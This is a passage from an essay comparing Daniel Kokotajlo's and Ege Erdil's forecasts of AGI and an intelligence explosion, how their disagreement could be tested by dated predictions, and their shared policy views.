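When the statement appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030. By the time he met Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Their main crux was whether an intelligence explosion would happen before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent.

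This question will be settled by a set date, and the answer will favor one of them. Kokotajlo's probability that the explosion comes by then is more than 2.5 times Erdil's, while Erdil's probability that it doesn't is at least 1.6 times Kokotajlo's. If 2027 and 2028 pass without an explosion, that would therefore be modest evidence for Erdil's view of AI, though it would show that anyone who had been sure of 2027 was wrong.

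Erdil also makes smaller predictions: by 2027, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These predictions are easy to check, but success wouldn't favor him over Kokotajlo, who expects far more, and failure would count against both. Their other crux is how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat us, and it has no date by which it can be checked.

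According to Patel, the two men agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that either was high enough for the world to need a plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Some of the 2023 skeptics reasoned similarly at much lower odds. One called a 1 percent risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die. The answer to a question can therefore change what someone believes without changing what they think governments should do.
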